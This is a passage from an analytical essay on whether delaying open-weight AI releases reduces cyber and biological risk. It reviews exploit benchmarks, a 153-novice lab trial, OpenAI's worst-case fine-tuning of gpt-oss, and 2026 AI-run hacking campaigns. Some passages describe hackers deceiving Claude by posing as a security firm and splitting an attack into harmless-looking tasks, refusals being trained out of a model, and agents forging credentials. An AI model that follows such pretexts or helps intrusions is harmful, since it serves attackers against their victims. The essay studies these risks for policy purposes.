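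Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) measured this step in *ExploitGym*. They gave AI agents 898 real flaws, each with an input that triggered it, and two hours per flaw to build a working exploit. The developers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, and the researchers had disabled the target programs' standard defences. The last column below divides the estimated cost of attempting all 898 by the number of successes.

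| Model | Access | Working exploits | Average cost per attempt | Cost per working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 157 | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 120 | $34.55 | About $260 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 54 | $25.43 | About $420 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 15 | $21.76 | About $1,300 |
| GLM-5.1 | Open-weight | 4 | $6.39 | About $1,430 |

GLM-5.1 cost the least of these models per attempt but the most per exploit. Opus 4.6 did nearly as badly, although Vidoc had shown that it could find some of the same flaws as Mythos. Anthropic saw a similar jump in its own tests on the Firefox browser, where Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts and Mythos produced 181.

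*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) shows where weaker models stop. It splits exploitation into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty line of code to running any instructions the attacker likes, and tests models on its 41 Chrome flaws. The eight models on general sale routinely reached the faulty code and crashed the program, but only GPT-5.5 among them reached the last step, on a single flaw. Mythos reached it on 18. Models earn credit for each step they complete, so Kimi K3 could later score 32 per cent without ever reaching the last one.

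These results are from May, and open models have improved since, as GLM-5.3's score on ExploitBench showed. In October, *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) reported tests on flaws whose details had never been public, so the models could not have seen the answers in training. GLM-5.3 scored 0.593 at attacking these flaws and Kimi K3 0.519, against 0.600 for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.

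Those scores suggest that the best open models are now close to at least one strong closed model. But the researchers chose just five pieces of software, all in areas they knew well, and gave partial credit for unfinished attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 0.133, far below both open models, so the scores may partly reflect how well each model worked with its harness.

The smallest models remain further behind. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, tested Qwen models that fit on a single graphics card. They gave each model a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and asked for an input that would crash the program, which is well short of an exploit. Of the ten tasks, every model solved most of the six easier ones, but the harder ones needed a 27-billion-parameter model. The models named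 the right function in almost every run, even when they failed, but had difficulty turning a correct idea into a working input.

Small open models can already do much of the work of finding vulnerabilities, as sceptics claim, but not most of the work of exploiting them. Large open models have since narrowed the capability gap in exploitation, so releasing a strong open model does change what attackers can do.

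### The cost of running a large model

The second claim is that being able to download a model does not mean being able to use it. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that most people who run models on their own hardware can manage only small ones. In Interconnects in April, Nathan Lambert guessed that a model of Mythos's size might have 8 trillion parameters, and that running it would take roughly 100 Nvidia H100 chips at about $10,000 a day. He warned readers not to treat these numbers as fact, since Anthropic has not published the model's size. He concluded that far fewer people could run such a model than could download it.

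The number of chips is at least plausible. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 100 of them could just hold 8 trillion parameters at one byte each. By the same calculation, the open model Kimi K3, with its 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 35 chips and cost about $3,500 a day to run. Most teenagers could not afford that, but an established ransomware group could for the length of a campaign.

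Most attackers wouldn't need to rent that many chips, because hosting companies run open models for many customers at once and charge by the token. AISI worked out what 100 million tokens would cost on its simulated company network, enough for one long attack:

| Model | Access | Cost of a 100-million-token run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Closed | About $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | About $46 |
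| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open-weight | $1.19 |

These figures use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open models through other companies, so the real costs may differ. Even so, Lambert's $10,000 would pay for more than 200 such runs with GLM-5.2.

A low price matters little if the attack fails, though, and on average both open models got less than halfway through this one. Criminals who use a hosting company also give up some of the privacy that makes open models attractive to them, because the host may be able to see their requests and close their accounts. Lambert's estimate is therefore best read as the price of running a frontier-size model without a host that could monitor its use.

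Cost makes an open model's release date matter more for attackers with many targets. CrowdStrike found that token budgets limited the hacking campaigns it studied more than engineering did. At AISI's prices, a group making one long run against each of 1,000 organisations would pay about $85,000 with Opus 4.6, $46,000 with GLM-5.2 and $1,190 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If all three models could breach a target, an open release makes attacking it much cheaper without adding any new ability.

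### How long the window lasts for different attackers

The window lasts longest for a novice who wants to exploit a new flaw. Someone without security training can't pick the one real defect out of 30 reports or finish a half-built exploit, so a small open model isn't enough. But Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos one evening to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete exploit by morning. The novice has to wait until an open model can do the same, and open models have been slower to catch up at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Cost would extend the wait only slightly, since a novice can buy tokens from a hosting company.

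Many attacks do not require finding a new flaw. The least skilled of the four groups CrowdStrike described used an ordinary closed model and ready-made instructions to break into government systems through common weaknesses. The lag gives organisations with such weaknesses almost no protection from novices.

A criminal group with one or two skilled members has a shorter wait. It can run a cheap scanner, check the best 30 or 40 findings by hand and write an exploit for the most promising one. It can also start from published patches, since a patch shows where the flaw was and many organisations take weeks to install it. Small open models already speed up the search, which leaves exploit writing as the slow step. The more the group's own skill can replace the missing model, the further its wait falls below the measured lag, and the wait is shortest for flaws as simple as the one in FreeBSD.

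A state's intelligence service loses least from the lag. It employs people who wrote exploits long before language models could, and $10,000 a day is a small sum for it. It can usually attack a single important target without a model like Mythos, but it works more slowly. Mythos wrote exploits in hours that expert testers said would have taken them weeks, and a service with that ability could attack many more targets at once.

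In the formula for the value of a lag, b is the share of attacks in which the attacker lacks only the model. It should be high for novices seeking new exploits, lower for skilled criminals and close to zero for a state with a single target. It should also be lower for attacks through common weaknesses, because older models can already help with them. The believer's value of 0.5 is reasonable if most of the attacks that matter would come from unskilled people using newly found flaws, but too high if they would come from professionals or exploit well-known weaknesses.

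## Whether the obstacles to a biological attack lie outside the model

A hacker with a working exploit already has most of an attack, but someone with accurate instructions for making a pathogen still has to obtain materials, do the laboratory work, produce enough of the pathogen and find a way to release it. Many sceptics think these physical stages stop nearly all would-be biological attackers. If they are right, it matters little when a model that can give the instructions becomes downloadable. In the formula for the value of a lag, b is the share of attacks in which the attacker lacks only the model's help. It would be close to zero for biology, however high it is for hacking.

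### The bottleneck claim

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, writes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that since the 1980s people have predicted that one new technology after another would let untrained people make biological weapons. She thinks these predictions overrate written instructions. Much of what makes an experiment work is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain through practice and cannot fully put into words. Some of it belongs to individuals, who may not realise that a habit of theirs is essential, and some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up.

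Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it, then sent samples and extensive protocols to a factory in Kazakhstan, but the staff there could not produce it. They learned what they were missing only when the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three more years. In all, the factory took five years to start production, even with Soviet resources and the designers' help.

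Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that to turn a pathogen into a weapon, attackers also have to produce it in quantity, keep it stable and spread it. Each stage takes different skills and can ruin the work of the one before. This is especially hard for groups working in secret, because secrecy hinders learning. She expects AI to change little of this, because novices cannot tell when a model's advice is wrong, and experts who can tell still have to test it in a laboratory.

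Scientists at SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, reply that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ enormously in difficulty. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate how long a beginner needs to learn each kind:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
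| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Sceptics argue that the simplest kinds of misuse require only the easier skills, which many people already have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. Most of those people had teachers and a working laboratory, though, so the numbers are weaker evidence about someone working alone and in secret.

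The two sides are partly describing different projects. The Soviet factory was trying to produce a weapon on an industrial scale, and it was stuck on the problem in the fourth row of the table. Jia and colleagues are writing about producing a pathogen in any quantity. Scale-up and delivery are larger obstacles for a disease like anthrax, which doesn't normally pass between people, than for one that spreads by itself. The bottleneck claim is therefore weakest for the pandemic viruses that worry people most.

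*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, goes further than SecureBio. Brent and McKelvey cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb as evidence that a determined amateur can complete difficult technical work. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 and concluded that all three, including Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus from synthetic DNA. If their conclusion is right, the lag for this kind of guidance ended in 2024, and later lags delay only the additional help that better models provide. But the study tested the models only in conversation, so it doesn't show whether a novice could have followed the advice.

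### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. The first group, of 76, could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

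The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers gave them goals but no methods, and taught them only safety techniques. They had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

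Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. That difference just missed statistical significance overall but reached it among those who attended nearly every session. People with models also got further through the work. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across the last four tasks, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.

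Nine completions are too few to reveal a moderate effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have made success anything from about a quarter as likely to more than twice as likely. The researchers had expected many more people to finish. They designed the trial around success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent.

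At the low success rate that occurred, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and about a 75 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. A doubling would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, or from five people to nine or ten in a group of this size. The trial is strong evidence against a very large effect. If models had raised the success rate to the planned 40 per cent, about 31 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did.

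Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1 (no effect), but they put the probability of some benefit at 85.5 per cent. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32. If 6.6 per cent of novices would have succeeded at these tasks without AI, an effect of that size would add about two successes per 100 novices.

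The trial tested only part of the bottleneck claim. Participants worked in a stocked laboratory, so they didn't have to buy materials or set anything up, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. No one attempted scale-up or delivery. Real attackers would face all of these obstacles, and the trial gives no evidence on whether AI helps with them.

Some of the results also fit the claim poorly. Five people completed the core tasks using only the internet and a laboratory. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor.

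### What stopped the participants

The success rate may have been low because the participants lacked skills that no text can teach, in which case better models won't raise it much. If the models gave them bad advice instead, better models could raise it a lot.

The trial provides evidence for both. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because video shows hand movements that text cannot convey. But the models also often gave wrong answers when participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA. Some people barely used the models, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to one. Heavier users did no better at growing cells, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

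A later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks supports the second explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports this work, by SecureBio and RAND, on the DNA task. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials, yet only 12 completed the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked. The 12 who succeeded were 41 per cent of those 29, compared with 21 per cent of the 56.

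Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the participants who chose wrongly might have failed at the lab work anyway. More importantly, they find that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and handle badly worded questions better. They think a new trial could find more uplift. That is reasonable, but the participants needed more than better advice, and no laboratory trial of similar size has yet reported results for 2026 models.

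The newest OpenAI model in the trial was GPT-5, which participants got in August 2025. The open model Kimi K2.6 had roughly matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index by April 2026. If Kimi K2.6 is also about as good at biology, the trial shows roughly how much help a novice could get from a model they could download in the spring of 2026. It cannot show how much more help the stronger open models released since then would give.

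Trials also take a long time compared with the lag. Four frontier models came out while the trial was running, according to a team member writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Preparing the trial took four people more than a year, and the results appeared nearly six months after the last session. The author proposes running such trials about twice a year, independently of particular releases. If a trial finds that a closed model is dangerous, the developer can still strengthen its safeguards. The author notes that this approach fails for releases that cannot be reversed, as with open weights.

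Apart from any benefit for vaccines, the lag lets researchers test a closed model some months before its open equivalent is released, and warn open developers before they publish. With a lag of four to seven months, a well-prepared team might just finish in time, though the team behind this trial would not have.

### Newer evidence on uplift

Most newer tests of uplift involve written plans. In one that Anthropic ran for Claude Mythos Preview, participants planned a catastrophic biological attack with the model's help. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, expert graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and credible in practice. The model tended to make plans too complicated and was poor at distinguishing workable approaches from unworkable ones. These weaknesses fit the bottleneck claim, but they are failures of the model's judgement, and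 later models may not share them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to imagine that a repeat of the trial had found a fivefold uplift. They associated that result with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This smaller rise in risk makes sense if other obstacles remain, or if many such outbreaks would not come from AI-assisted novices. A fivefold uplift would be nearly twice the upper limit of the interval that Hong and colleagues found for 2025 models.

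Machines may eventually supply some of the missing hands-on skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into a molecular biology experiment and run the equipment. Turner writes that such laboratories can reduce the expertise their users need. But AutoDNA still depended on people to build it, prepare its materials and fix some equipment failures, and its demonstrations involved no living cells. These demonstrations do not show that a novice could do dangerous work. For now, an attacker would also need access to such a laboratory, whose operators can check who is using it and for what.

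### A worst-case test of an open model

Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger one as dangerous as a capable attacker could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). It assumed that the attacker had expertise in AI training and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but lacked the means to build such a model from scratch.

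The researchers first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without much loss of ability. They then trained it further on biological problems while it used a web browser. They compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 on one, by a single point, and scored lower on the rest. On four tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On most of OpenAI's tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well as the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release.

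Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological help available from open models but would not advance it much. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The study applied the marginal-risk approach, and its comparison was demanding because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. The researchers also gave the other open models no equivalent training, so the study may have overstated gpt-oss's lead over them.

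The study did not establish that gpt-oss was harmless in absolute terms, and the researchers said they were not making a final judgement of its risk. They tested the model with questions, not laboratory work. OpenAI rated o3, the closed model used for comparison, below "High" in biology, its threshold for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. But it was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT agent, as High. OpenAI could use this reasoning to publish gpt-oss partly because the model was behind the closed frontier, so a developer about to publish a model level with that frontier could not rely on the same argument.

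Both comparisons have changed since 2025. Open models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are far stronger in general than the three in the study, so a developer who repeated it today could release a much more capable model and still find that it added little. The closed model in the study, o3, is long out of date. The study supports releasing gpt-oss in 2025, but it supports later releases only if their developers repeat the work.

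It isn't clear that the obstacles to a biological attack lie outside the model. In a July 2025 comparison of seven developers, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a human uplift trial for biological risk only for Anthropic, which had given small groups up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. It listed none for DeepSeek, Meta or Z.ai, all of which published open-weight models. Z.ai has since helped to write a risk framework that calls for intensive testing of the strongest open models. Biological risk can be assessed in other ways, but without human trials it is harder to know whether a model that scores well on written questions would help someone in a laboratory.

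### What closed models can now do

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could in effect replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic calls the limiting factor in developing new weapons.

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty. Anthropic was less worried about Sonnet 5, a smaller closed model. It thought the model would give limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but was unsure how much it might speed up people with existing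 expertise.

These are a developer's judgements about its own products, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the view that powerful models need a careful owner. They also concern what the models can do, and nobody has tested them by following an attacker from plan to weapon. But Anthropic also has a reason not to admit that a product is close to a dangerous threshold, since customers then have to put up with stricter safeguards. The warning should be taken seriously, though it is weaker evidence than a published trial would be.

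It is also compatible with the novice trial's result, because it concerns different people. A novice with a model still lacks equipment, materials, practice and colleagues, whereas a well-resourced group may have all of these but lack one kind of specialist. The model could well supply that expertise. In biology, b may therefore be low for novices and higher for organised groups with money and trained staff. This is roughly the opposite of hacking, where b should be highest for unskilled people.

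The bottleneck claim is less reassuring than it first appears, because if expertise is what has kept capable groups from succeeding, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues, a model that could stand in for an expert would remove the most important obstacle. She answers that expertise depends on teams and hands-on practice, so a model can supply only part of it. No public laboratory trial has settled how much a model could help trained people. According to a piece written for METR, trials with expert teams would be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define.

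Closed access probably matters more in biology than in hacking while it lasts, because developers have put their strongest safeguards on biology. Releasing an equivalent open model would therefore remove more protection against biological attacks than against cyberattacks. Existing estimates of the lag measure cyber skills or general ability, so they don't show when such a model might be released.

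### When attack is quick and defence takes years

Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks biology may heavily favour attackers. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he disputed an industry letter's claim that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that sufficiently capable models might make it possible to turn viruses into pandemic weapons quickly, with widely available materials. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, as evidence that defence takes years.

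The bottleneck claim denies the first half of this argument. If attackers need years of practice and teamwork, as the Soviet factory did, attack is slow too. Amodei presents the asymmetry as a worry and wants both closed and open models tested before release to settle it. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and says that testing would have to be global, including China, to work.

The second half is a problem for people who value the lag. Suppose a dangerous capability appears in a closed model today, an open equivalent follows in six months, and adequate vaccines and other defences take three years. Defenders would have done a sixth of the work when the weights came out, and society would be exposed for the remaining two and a half years. Doubling the lag to a year would let them finish a third of the work first, but would still leave two years of exposure.

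A shorter period of exposure still reduces the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that open access to the capability creates a 1 per cent chance each year of a catastrophic attack until the defences are ready, and that closed access prevents all such attacks. Without a lag, society is exposed for three years and the total risk is about 3.0 per cent. A six-month lag reduces it to about 2.5 per cent. If the attack would kill a million people, the lag saves about 5,000 lives on average.

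The calculation shows why people who fear pandemics can value even a few months' lag, but the result depends heavily on the annual risk. If physical obstacles hold that risk to 0.01 per cent, the same lag saves about 50 lives on average, and the benefits lost by delaying useful open models matter much more. The calculation also leaves out the fact that closed access is imperfect.

The time-window argument is therefore weaker in biology than in cyber security. Someone who relies on it has to show that preparation began well before the closed model appeared, or that some useful defences can be ready within months. Otherwise the argument supports a delay of years, which is open to Toner's objections to long restrictions.

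### Controls on materials and equipment

Some defences take less time than a vaccine. If materials and equipment are the bottleneck, governments can make them harder for attackers to get, whichever model the attackers use. In November 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* listed a report in *Science* that the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, to "tempered praise" from experts. According to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the RAND Corporation recommends several layers of protection, including restricted access to AI tools, screening of orders for key materials and detection of misuse. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI and security, says "the window for building preventive infrastructure is open now".

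Ben Ouagrham-Gormley favours export controls and inspections, and would not begin by regulating new technology such as AI. Export controls force a secret programme to piece together equipment from different suppliers, some of it incompatible, so it must run more experiments and has more chances to fail. She wants rich countries to help those with weak controls or none, and the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, to add on-site inspections. Even the threat of a visit has made past programmes stop work or move their equipment.

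Unlike a delayed release, such controls also work against people who misuse a closed model or use no AI at all. A screening rule keeps working after the weights come out. If the sceptics are right about the bottlenecks, an official with limited time and money should probably spend them on screening before arguing over release dates.

But the sceptics also have reason to care about timing, because an obstacle protects society only while it remains in place, and the controls that would strengthen it are still incomplete. A lag of months could help defences such as the new American rules on DNA orders, since checking orders doesn't require anyone to invent and manufacture a vaccine. If a government were half a year from closing a serious gap in screening, holding back a dangerous open model until then could be worthwhile even to someone who thinks the model adds only a little. Once the gap was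 closed, another six months of delay would help less.

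## What harm has followed near-frontier open-weight releases

Laboratory trials and benchmarks measure what a model could help someone do. Past releases offer a more direct test of whether the lag prevents harm. Developers have published strong open-weight models since DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, so attackers have had almost two years to use them. If the lag had been preventing much harm, some of it should have appeared after the weights were released.

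### What each side should expect

People who think the lag protects society should expect attacks to rise in the months after a near-frontier open release, and investigators to trace many of them to the new model. They should also expect new attackers, since people whom closed developers had refused or banned could now get help.

Sceptics should expect little change in harm after a near-frontier open-weight release. In their view, capable groups already had closed models or skilled staff, so they would switch to the open model only if it was cheaper or more convenient. The number of victims would depend mainly on how well organisations protected themselves.

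The test is imprecise because neither prediction is quantified. A rise in attacks after a release supports those who think the lag buys safety only if the published weights caused it. A few months without a rise support the sceptics only if attackers had time to adopt the model and investigators would have noticed attacks that used it.

### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

Attacks by groups that use AI rose 89 per cent in 2025, the year of R1's release, according to CrowdStrike figures in NTD's *China Steals AI Capabilities It Can’t Build, Cybersecurity Firm Says*. The rise fits what people who think the lag buys safety predicted, but the figure doesn't separate open models from closed ones, and CrowdStrike said that AI had mostly sped up existing techniques.

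The best-documented AI-run hacking campaign of 2025 used a closed model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hackers Automate Cyber-Attacks With AI-Powered Claude Code* (2025) describes the espionage operation, which Anthropic disclosed that November. The hackers, who probably worked for the Chinese state, told Claude that it was employed by a legitimate security firm and broke the attack into tasks that looked harmless. They targeted about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. People made only four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. DeepSeek had published R1 eight months before the attack, but the hackers chose to deceive Claude instead, presumably because it was better at the work.

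State-linked groups were using DeepSeek V4-Pro within about three months of its release in April 2026. The security company Deepwatch describes a July campaign against government systems, supply chains and financial infrastructure in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. Analysts attributed it with high confidence to suspected Chinese state-sponsored operators, who used V4-Pro for reasoning and Anthropic's Claude Code to carry out commands. Claude Code can also run other companies' models, so it is unclear whether the operators used a Claude model.

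Another Chinese-speaking operator, known as knaithe, used DeepSeek with an open-source agent to look for weak points in network equipment and data-science systems. Deepwatch reports that the agent automated the search, but that its unaided attempts to exploit what it found stalled at first. This fits the benchmark results, in which open models were better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

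In August the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 said that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine tasks to AI and using it to develop malicious software. This claim comes closest to the believers' prediction. Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), a Bloomberg story, adds that DeepSeek's models are popular with hackers in China because they perform well and users can customise them. Customising a model is much easier with its weights. However, TeamT5 couldn't always identify which model a group had used, and it measured the increase from when the groups adopted AI, not from any particular release.

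There is much less evidence about GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which came out in June and July. The accounts of the autumn's largest AI-driven attacks name neither. GLM-5.3, published in August, appears in one of them, within about two months of its release. Attackers may have needed more time to adopt Kimi K3, or found it too expensive. They may also not have needed the strongest open model, because a weaker one was enough for the attacks they planned.

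### Vapor Panda's 200 targets

The best evidence for those who believe the lag buys safety is a campaign that CrowdStrike described in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (29 October 2026). Vapor Panda is the company's name for a China-linked espionage group active since 2021. Over 11 days from 17 October, the group used AI agents running mainly on DeepSeek to target more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications providers and, according to the National Law Review (2026), 19 American organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear power.

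The group ran the agents in ARTEX, an open-source harness developed in China for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system to find its weaknesses. According to iTnews, ARTEX gives a model a command shell, a shared record of its discoveries, and a planner that divides an intrusion into tasks for several agents. When one route fails, the agents try another. People still chose Vapor Panda's targets and gave instructions at important points. In one case, the operator told the agents to find Windows machines not running CrowdStrike's security software.

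ARTEX added speed. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500 (The Vanguard USA, 2026). The agents could also work on many targets at once.

Estimates of the campaign's harm depend on which count of victims one uses. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group was active inside nine organisations after breaking in, and that it installed a hidden program there to keep its access. The company also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets had been compromised, including cases in which it had only moderate confidence that an intrusion had succeeded. Nine is therefore a safe minimum for the number of break-ins and 140 a reasonable estimate, while the figure of 200 is the number of attempts.

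The methods were familiar. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes an intrusion at a pharmaceutical company. The agent sent a login message without the signature that should have proved it genuine, and exploited a flaw in how the system read certain files. Together these gave it access to the service that issues credentials to the company's cloud machines, and from there it gained access to an administrator's account.

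At a Greek government body, the attackers relied on old stolen data. The operator gave the agent a 2022 copy of the mail server's user directory, which contained authentication keys the organisation had probably never replaced. The agent used them to forge an administrator's credential and read people's email. It found the internal network's settings in one user's sent messages, then connected with another key, which the operator said came from a leak in May 2024. CrowdStrike did not name the organisation. Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* points to similarities with a breach of the Greek foreign ministry, which the head of the country's cyber security authority attributed to a known Chinese group.

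The Greek case supports the sceptics, because the group had stolen the keys by some other means, and the keys would have worked with or without AI. The organisation had left the same keys in place for four years, so a few more months of lag would have helped only if it had changed them in that time.

The whole campaign is harder for sceptics to explain away than a single break-in. Vapor Panda could perhaps have broken into any one of its 200 targets by hand, but it probably could not have attacked all of them in 11 days. The extra attacks depended on AI, even though the group was already skilled. In the formula for the value of a lag, b is the share of attacks that depend on AI in this way, so b could be much higher when a state attacks hundreds of targets than when it attacks one.

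### Storm-0940 and the South Korean banks

Microsoft had reported a separate ARTEX campaign on 21 October. It attributed a breach at the software company ConnectWise to Storm-0940, another China-aligned group. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) reports that the group tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants, customers' separate areas in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said most of the group's targeting failed. The security company Huntress confirmed unauthorised access to 162 corporate accounts, according to Infobae's *Hackers vinculados a China usaron un sistema de IA* (2026).

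Storm-0940's results depended on the credentials it had. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) describes a password-guessing campaign from 10 to 14 October that made more than 151,000 attempts on 327 accounts. Microsoft saw none succeed. The later break-ins used stolen credentials for ConnectWise's backup application, which customers had already authorised to access their systems.

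Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) reports that the group often gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it. ConnectWise took several services offline while it investigated, and took days to restore service to its backup customers. But Microsoft did not name a model, and ARTEX can use any model, so the case is not evidence that open weights mattered.

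The South Korean bank attacks involved a less experienced attacker, or at least a smaller operation. From late September to early October, someone used ARTEX to steal customer data from several financial companies. CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker seeking money, and the evidence pointed to one person. At least nine banks had reported attacks or been named in the press as targets, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026), though it isn't certain that the same person attacked them all. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that 25,000 people were affected at one of these banks and 40,000 at another.

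This attacker certainly used open-weight models. ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and the attacker also used GLM-5.3 and the closed model Grok 4.6 in Claude Code. The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker also asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data. The believers predicted new attackers like this one, who used these tools to breach several financial companies alone within a few weeks. But the attacker got in through secondary systems, including a service that lets brokers check on loans and a system for employees' phones. The published accounts don't establish whether the person could have done this without AI.

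### Whether open weights made the difference

DeepSeek publishes its weights but also sells access to its models as a service. An attacker who uses the service depends on DeepSeek much as a user of Claude depends on Anthropic, and could do the same if the weights had never been published. Publication matters when attackers run the weights themselves, or buy access from some other company that does. The main cases therefore need sorting by how the attacker reached the model:

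| Case | Models named | How the attacker reached them | Confirmed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude espionage campaign, September 2025 | Claude | Anthropic's service | Break-ins at a few of about 30 targets |
| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | Mainly DeepSeek; one other commercial model | Unknown | Intruders active inside nine organisations |
| Storm-0940, September and October 2026 | None | Unknown | Access to at least 162 accounts |
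| South Korean banks, September and October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3, Grok 4.6 | DeepSeek probably through a proxy or reseller | Data on about 65,000 people at two banks |

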